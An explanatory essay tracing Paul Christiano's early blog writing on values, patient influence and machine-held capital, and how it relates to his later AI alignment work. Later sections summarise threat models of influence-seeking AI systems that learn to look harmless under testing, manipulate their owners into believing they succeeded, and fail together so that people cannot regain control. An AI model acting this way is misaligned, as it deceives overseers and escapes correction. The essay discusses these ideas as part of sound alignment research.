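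He also thought altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources, mainly because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations. This is true only if altruists do more than 99 times as much good with each unit of resources as everyone else. In that case, the future can be within a factor of 10 of his ideal only if altruistic values end up with roughly a tenth of all influence, or if bargaining makes other people's resources much more useful to altruists. If altruists had 1 percent and gained nothing from bargaining, the future would be at least 50 times worse than his ideal. Much of his optimism therefore depends on altruism becoming common, which he expected.

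A commenter objected that all this assumes humans will build systems with stable values before their own values change much, that they will give those systems altruistic values, and that the systems will survive competition. Christiano conceded that he had not addressed how values might change in the short term, "particularly during a transition to machine intelligences". He thought humanity would probably manage, with a probability between 50 and 90 percent, mainly because everybody wants the same outcome and nobody could yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident they were too hard to overcome. He was less worried about competitors that couldn't plan ahead, because he expected them to lose eventually unless they first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The commenter replied that systems with stable values might be too inefficient to last that long.

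### What if the patient people are fanatics?

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) divides Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes all of them: that people who care about the long term will have the most influence, that their values will be close to Christiano's, and that if both are true, the future will be good.

Crawford borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory in which a group's share of the population rises when its values spread faster than average:

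d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

Here *x* is the group's share, *f* is the rate at which its values spread, and *f̄* is the population's average rate. If far-sighted altruists start at 1 percent with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1, the altruists reach about 60 percent after ten steps. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who also care intensely about the future, and who start at 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8. The altruists rise to just over 20 percent and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

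Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster than altruists indefinitely, but altruists are also unlikely to outgrow every such group indefinitely. Fanatics do well in times of fear and crisis, and they may be more willing to seize power. Crawford chose the growth rates in his model, so it can't predict who will win, but it shows a gap in Christiano's argument. Selection for patience helps a patient Nazi as much as a patient altruist, and Christiano's only evidence that altruists would be more numerous was his impression of the people he knew.

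Crawford also doubts that patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. People who care about the far future may hesitate to take drastic action for fear of making a mistake, while a politician with short-term aims can have lasting effects without intending to. This objection is weaker over thousands of years, because patient people can keep accumulating influence, but much stronger if a single event, such as the development of powerful AI, settles matters early. Crawford's objection to the third premise is that even well-meaning people in complete control might fail to give an AI their values, or might give it values they would later regret.

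### Trying to change values on purpose

Moral advocacy, as Christiano discussed it, means trying to change a society's values in the hope that the change lasts into the far future. He opposed it in June 2013, both because he thought success was far-fetched and, more strongly, because he thought such a change would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

In the 2017 post *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann describes Christiano's objection as an argument that spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones, and the efforts cancel out. Suppose two groups can each spend their money on preventing a disaster, which is worth 3 units to each group, or on persuasion, which gains 5 for the group that does it and takes 5 from the other. If both work on the disaster, each gains 6. If both try to persuade, neither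 gains anything. But either group can raise its total from 6 to 8 by switching to persuasion while the other works on the disaster. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each group does better by choosing persuasion, but both do worse if both choose it.

*Considerations for growing the pie*, a LessWrong post about whether to enlarge the total available to everyone or seek a larger share of it, quotes Christiano on why he would cooperate. He asks readers to imagine a prisoner's dilemma with a perfect copy of themselves made a few seconds ago. Most would hesitate to betray the copy, since it will probably make the same choice. He then asks how long ago the copy must have been made for betrayal to make sense. Such cases led him to cooperate often, even without a realistic hope of getting anything in return, and he thought the reasoning might apply even more strongly to groups.

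Christiano also gave a practical reason: altruists need other people's help and approval, and they are more likely to get it for projects that most people consider good. He also wanted to give some weight to other people's preferences, even those he would still disagree with after reflection. He estimated that persuading another 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 percent better through its effect on far-future values.

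The decision-theoretic reason works best when the other side reasons similarly. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the people who gain the most power work to get a larger share while telling everyone else to enlarge the total. The post's author agreed that altruists should at least protect themselves and reciprocate.

### How much better is the ideal future?

Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, had made the opposite case on his website, Reducing Suffering. Brian Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with preventing suffering, takes the example of people who want to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let *P* be the chance that humans survive and settle space, *s* the supporters' share of influence, and *E* the value of an ordinary human future compared with the ideal one. Raising *P* by *X* percent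 is worth about *X* × *P* × (*s* + *E*). Raising the number of supporters by *Y* percent is worth about *Y* × *P* × *s*. Dividing the first by the second gives

(*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *E*/*s*).

With 5,000 supporters among 500 million people competing to shape the future, *s* is 0.00001. Tomasik supposes that *E* is 0.0001, which favors work on survival by a factor of 11. But recruiting 1 percent more supporters, or 50 people, is much easier than raising humanity's chance of survival by 1 percent. If it is 1,000 times easier, spreading values is better by a factor of about 90.

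Christiano's guess that humanity's values are perhaps 10 times worse than his own changes the answer. If *E* is 0.1, the advantage of survival rises from 11 to about 10,000, and work on survival is still better by a factor of 10 even if recruiting is 1,000 times easier. They therefore disagree about priorities largely because they disagree about how good an ordinary future would be, which neither could measure.

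Tomasik later added a note naming "Against moral advocacy" as a response to his essay. He had resisted its arguments at first but came to find the case for compromise more persuasive than he had realised. He still welcomed efforts to help people discover what they care about through arguments and thought experiments. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, he distinguishes this from manipulation. If someone gives you a good argument against the death penalty, you may be glad to have heard it even though you used to disagree. Smear tactics and ominous music may also change your mind, but you have reason to resent them. Two opposed groups that rely on such methods would both gain by agreeing to stop and spending the money on something else.

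Baumann adds that values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare and a selfish person loses little if a neighbour becomes an altruist. He also thinks advocacy can matter even if values eventually revert, because the people it persuades may first influence important events such as the development of AI. This is a good reply to Christiano's low estimate, which covered only the effect on far-future values.

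The dispute is sharpest over animals, which Christiano gave as one example of what advocates want people to care about. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), Jacy Reese Anthis argues for extending moral concern to all sentient beings, including artificial minds. Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how such concern spreads, says nobody has ever told him they like to keep their moral circle small. He thinks most people hold that attitude casually and don't mind changing it, so advocacy hardly counts as an attack on their values. Animals pose a further difficulty for Christiano because a bargain among human groups protects those who can take part in it, and animals can't. They will do well out of the bargain only if enough of the people making it already care about them.

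Anthis also rejects the optimism behind Christiano's position. Anthis expects powerful beings to keep using weaker ones for labour, experiments and entertainment, and he puts the expected value of the far future close to zero. If he is right, there is much less reason to protect humanity's future without also trying to improve its values.

### Will people come to agree?

Christiano would have less to worry about if most people eventually reached similar moral views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the argument that they will, because people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and many apparent moral disputes are really about facts. The paper argues that this supports only very limited convergence. That seems right, since health and wealth are useful for almost any aim. People may agree on their value while they are scarce,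 then disagree about how to use the resources of a galaxy.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise finds no strong grounds for thinking that society will converge on a nearly ideal form. This is compatible with Christiano's view, since he expected a bargain rather than full agreement and allowed for a tenfold loss. If different groups divide the universe's resources and a tenth goes to people who share your values, you get at least a tenth of what you hoped for, provided the others don't create things you consider terrible. But a tenfold loss is still enormous to someone who cares about the far future. MacAskill (2025) therefore argues in *Better Futures* for making good futures even better as well as preventing catastrophe.

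*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that values and institutions might become locked in this century. Christiano's case for leaving values alone is weakest if that happens, because selection for patience takes about 160 years in the example above. An early lock-in would preserve the values of whoever held power at the time, patient or not.

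## Machine intelligence and the path to Christiano's alignment work

In "Machine intelligence and capital accumulation", from May 2014, Christiano described how such a lock-in might happen. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little effect on today's world, or at least none that anyone could have predicted. Christiano thought human-level AI might change this, so that the distribution of resources soon after its arrival could have very long-lasting consequences. He stressed that he was trying to work out what was likely to happen, not what ought to happen.

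### How a 1 percent share could last

Christiano begins with a model he calls naive, in which people produce next year's resources mostly from this year's, and whoever controls the old resources also controls the new ones. He prefers to count values instead of people, because one person can have several values that conflict. The influence of a set of values is the share of the world's resources that people use to serve it. Utilitarianism counts as a set of values, and so does Barack Obama's self-interest.

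Suppose one set of values controls resources *R* in a world with total resources *W*, and everyone invests everything at a growth rate of *g*. After *t* years its share is

*R*(1 + *g*)^*t* / *W*(1 + *g*)^*t* = *R*/*W*

so 1 percent today is still 1 percent in a thousand years. Values that favour spending lose ground until patient values hold nearly everything, and then the shares stop moving.

Christiano thought the model failed mainly because the world's most important resources are people, and nobody can control what the next generation of people will want. Even if 1 percent of people share your values today, their children may not. Machines could be different, because their owners, or the machines that build them, might choose their values directly. The 1 percent of machines that share your values could then produce 1 percent of the next generation, with the same values.

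Income is another obstacle. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and about 30 percent of it goes to the owners of capital. Someone who owns 1 percent of the capital receives $0.3 trillion, or 0.3 percent of output. Once machines do all the work, that person also owns about 1 percent of the machines and collects 1 percent of the $70 trillion that used to go to workers. Their income rises to $1 trillion, or 1 percent of output.

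Christiano concluded that under present conditions the owner's influence will decay. That is true if workers invest everything they earn, as in the naive model. But real workers spend most of their wages, so an investor who reinvests a 5 percent return in an economy growing at 3 percent gains relative influence. The 0.3 percent figure mostly shows that capital buys less influence today than it would in an automated economy.

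Governments also tax large fortunes and redistribute the money, partly because votes are spread much more evenly than wealth. Christiano expected that machines able to argue as persuasively as humans might win political representation, at least in some states. If 1 percent of the machines shared your values and all machines had an equal say, the machines that shared your values would have votes in proportion to their wealth, and there would be no particular reason for politics to reduce their share of the wealth.

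Finally, owners die, and it is hard to find managers who share their exact goals. A machine could have exactly the same goals, and once technology stopped changing much, the same machine or copies of it could continue as manager indefinitely.

He considered the objection that accidents would still disperse people's wealth. He replied that if the economy grows by 2 percent and accidents destroy 1 percent, everyone's wealth still grows by 1 percent. If lucky strangers pick up what others lose, their position is profitable, and in an automated economy an investor can own 1 percent of whatever makes those gains.

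All of this depends on whether owners can determine what their machines value. Christiano wrote that they "probably, eventually" could. If they can't, shares of influence may still become permanent, but machines with alien values could first gain a large part of the world's influence. Using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he said the world might then end in a "whimper" rather than a "bang", with its potential permanently reduced but no single disaster. He also warned against welcoming such machines out of open-mindedness. Respect for other beings' freedom is one of our own values, and he saw no more reason to expect it automatically from machines than from bacteria or corporations.

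### The economics since then

Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reaches a similar conclusion starting from the work of Thomas Piketty, an economist who argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past because workers and capital need each other. For example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate more capital, the return on it falls and wages rise, which has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 percent. If machines can do all the work, extra capital is useful without extra workers, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

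That supports the income step in Christiano's argument and explains why the naive model fits the past so badly. Trammell also expects owners to gain more control over their successors. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who can't spend it quickly, and AI agents may be much easier to bind to a plan than people. American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

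A 1 percent share still might not stay at 1 percent. Trammell expects the richest investors to earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies, which now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. If an investor's wealth grows by 20 percent a year while the world's grows by 21 percent, the investor's share halves in about 84 years. Many people would start with almost nothing to invest, since about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

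The two accounts differ most on taxation. Trammell thinks redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and because people consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. Christiano expected the opposite because he imagined machines having political representation. Trammell sees a different obstacle in capital's ability to move abroad. If capital in two countries earns 5 percent a year and one of them raises its taxes, new investment would have to shift for around a decade before the other country had twice as much capital. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes one year. An effective tax would therefore require countries to cooperate.

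People who expect AI to reward the wealthy also have a reason to save before it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that think AI may one day replace all human labour but don't know when or whether it will. If it does, each household receives AI labour in proportion to (*k*/*K*)^λ, where *k* is its capital on that date and *K* is the average. Christiano's reasoning corresponds to λ = 1. If λ is 2, and half the population owns three quarters of the wealth, with wealth split equally within each half, the richer half receives 90 percent of the AI labour.

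With λ = 1, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85 percent if households accept the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when such AI will arrive, and at 16.34 percent if they accept those of the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the competition for AI labour, it is about 3 percent. Because every household saves more, none gets ahead, and all give up consumption for nothing. Christiano had made a related point when he wrote that nobody in the naive model should expect to come into 1 percent of the world's resources except by investing.

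Maresca gives all households the same wealth and beliefs at the start, so the model can't show whether inequality would grow. It also predicts savings of around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The model assumes that wealth determines who controls AI labour, so it isn't independent evidence for that part of Christiano's argument.

Both economic accounts treat AI as property that serves its owners. A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that AIs are more likely to end up owning the capital themselves, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AIs will understand better than people do. The human share may then fall to roughly zero, in which case owning shares in AI companies today would not protect anyone's influence for long.

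### The forecasts of August 2014

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano gave human-level AI "more than a 1-in-5 chance" of arriving in his lifetime. He expected growth to become at least ten times faster and human wages to fall, probably very far. He also expected that human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future, though he considered this more speculative.

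His case for faster growth begins with a story he calls stereotyped. Suppose a year of work by AI researchers makes AI half as expensive. The same budget then buys twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that three months, and progress becomes infinite within a year of the first halving. Christiano thought diminishing returns would eventually stop this, but only at a level far beyond human abilities. Even without better technology, an economy of robots that build robots could grow much faster than one that has to wait for people to grow up. He also pointed out that 10,000 years ago the world economy took about 1,500 years to double, compared with about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth.

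One reader objected that investors were buying 30-year US government bonds at low interest rates, which they would not do if they expected a boom. The reply was that markets are bad at pricing such distant events because they get almost no feedback on them.

Christiano expected growth and lower wages together to be good for human welfare overall, since people could live well without working. He worried more that machines would pursue values no human shared. He gave the example of PepsiCo, which would be unlikely to end up controlling 30 percent of the world's resources and pursuing a mission no human cared about, because it consists of people who are legally bound to serve other people. A company run by machines might keep pursuing profit for its own sake, and people would find it hard to supervise. If the economy had the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, each of 7 billion people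 would have to manage a thousand of them, and the workers would soon plan better than their managers. He thought regulation could prevent this at a lower cost than it could prevent falling wages, but that most people wouldn't care enough to demand it.

He has since come to expect advanced AI sooner. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. That is much harder than matching a human, so his views have changed more than the percentages alone would indicate. AI researchers as a group were more cautious. Trammell cites a survey of 2,778 of them that implies a 25 percent chance by 2058 of machines able to do all human work, and a 50 percent chance only shortly after 2100. But the survey predates much of the recent progress.

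AI systems can now do a good deal of skilled work that no machine could do in 2014, but the economic changes are less clear. According to Trammell, capital's share of income in American business outside farming has recently risen to as much as 44 percent. Christiano's argument implies such a rise, but this one could have other causes. Growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady for centuries. That doesn't refute Christiano's forecasts about growth and wages, because both are about a world in which AI can do everything people can.

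### Links he draws himself

Christiano's later work on alignment seems to follow naturally from these essays, though he drew only some of the connections himself. The clearest connection is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which considers the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from people's, might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can do something equivalent. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. If the humans form 99 equal groups that each compete as well as the AI does, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99 percent. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had made this argument, which uses the same arithmetic as the May 2014 essay.

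The assumption can fail if people care less about the distant future than the AI does. Christiano, who cites his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* on this point, expects the AI to gain a one-time advantage, after which the shares hold steady. For example, if only a tenth of what humans want concerns the long run, their 99 percent share counts as 9.9 percent. The AI's 1 percent then gives it 1 part in 10.9 of the long-run influence, or about 9 percent. This closely resembles how impatient values lose ground in the naive model.

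The new element in 2019 was that human owners would depend on AI assistants to compete for them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory and AI for many years, objected that an assistant that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival plans far ahead and exploits them. Christiano answered that by a short-term wish he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and that he seemed to use the narrow meaning when arguing for safety and the broad one when arguing that the assistant could compete. Christiano said the narrow methods were only steps in training a more capable system. He also conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because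 it seemed like a good idea at the time.

He makes another connection in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), where he writes that he finds the golden rule very compelling and links to a post about it, apparently his own 2014 essay. Here he asks which AIs would be good successors to humanity even if they didn't do what we wanted. He imagines simulating evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. In the comments he suggests handing over control with the same probability that its members would do so for a civilisation like theirs. He describes the scheme as implausible, but it applies the golden rule to beings who would otherwise never have a future of their own.

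He also criticises people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants "whatever they choose to do". His criticism closely resembles the warning about open-mindedness at the end of the May 2014 essay. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes this passage, suggests that pessimism about unaligned AI often relies on a stereotype, usually of a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If AIs instead pick up many human concerns in training, their futures may be less alien than Christiano feared in 2014.

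### Resemblances that readers can see afterwards

By 2018 Christiano was calling the problem of getting machines to serve their owners "AI alignment". In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His example is an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is wrong about what the person wants, but is still aligned because it was trying to buy what they wanted.

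The blog had assumed that owners would eventually solve this problem, but the 2018 definition sets a lower standard than the blog did. A machine that manages a fortune for centuries has to share its owner's values, or be very good at working out what they imply, because the owner won't be there to correct it. Christiano doesn't trace the definition to the blog. In a postscript, he says he originally described the problem as part of "the AI control problem", a term he took from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and used "alignment" for the broader task of building AI that shares human values. The control problem also includes measures such as locking an AI in a secure box, which his definition of alignment excludes.

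The resemblance is stronger in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes how things might go wrong. It begins with a slow failure that Christiano again calls a "whimper". Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, and much worse at achieving what they really want, such as preventing crime. Over time, powerful systems with measurable goals come to steer society. In August 2014 he had written that he would be sad if our descendants pursued uninteresting values that we gave them because they were "easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time". Both texts discuss companies, but the owners are in a worse position in the 2019 text. Investors still own shares in profitable corporations and try to use the profits to change the world, but legal ownership no longer gives them influence because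 their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

He then describes a failure that ends with a "bang". Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because good performance is a good way to get people to rely on it. Tests for good behaviour may only teach it to look harmless. If society comes to depend on many such systems, a war or a cyberattack could cause them to fail together, and people might be unable to regain control.

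In 2013 Christiano found it hopeful that almost any long-term aim is a reason to gather resources first, because altruists could then keep up with selfish people. In *What failure looks like*, he says one reason to expect training to produce influence-seeking systems is that many different goals lead to seeking influence. He says none of the post's concerns are novel, but he doesn't cite Rational Altruist for them. The post's account of how training might select such systems comes from machine learning, and the 2014 essays contain nothing like it.

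### Methods that came from elsewhere

The blog contributed much less to his methods for building aligned AI. In *Approval directed agents*, first published late in 2014, he imagines a man called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is safer than giving Arthur a goal and letting him work out how to achieve it, but it can make him less effective. In chess, Arthur may pass over an excellent move because Hugh wouldn't understand why it was good.

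A reader of *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from an uploaded copy of Hugh. The answer was that Arthur predicts what Hugh would approve of and doesn't need to simulate him, just as a machine with a goal predicts the results of its actions without simulating the universe.

This approach grew out of Christiano's writing on Ordinary Ideas. In 2012 he tried there to formalise what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which people specify a procedure for working out an AI's goal instead of the goal itself. His version defined the goal as whatever a particular person would decide on after thinking for an extremely long time with almost unlimited computing power. *Abstract approval-direction* compares the later proposal with designs of this kind, in which an AI maximises a utility function, a mathematical measure of how good each outcome is.

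The important difference is how much the person has to work out. Someone judging whole futures might have to settle every question about what society should become, while an overseer judging an AI's next action needs to know only what the AI knows. For example, if a diamond is in one of two boxes, the overseer has to find out which one only if the AI already knows. Arthur is also quite unlike the machines in the May 2014 essay, which share their owners' values and pass them on to their successors, because he has no long-term aim of his own to pass on.

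An overseer who has to understand everything the AI knows will eventually be unable to keep up. Christiano's answer was iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI assistant so that together they can handle harder questions than the person could alone. Developers then train a new AI to do what the team does, but faster, and repeat the process with the new AI as the assistant. In his replies to Dai, Christiano lists approval as one of three possible ways to train the new AI at each round, along with imitating the overseer and learning what the overseer wants in a narrow task.

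Christiano did not anticipate this procedure, which depends on methods for training learning systems, on Rational Altruist. His career had also moved toward the study of learning systems. According to Filan (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 before going to OpenAI to work on alignment.
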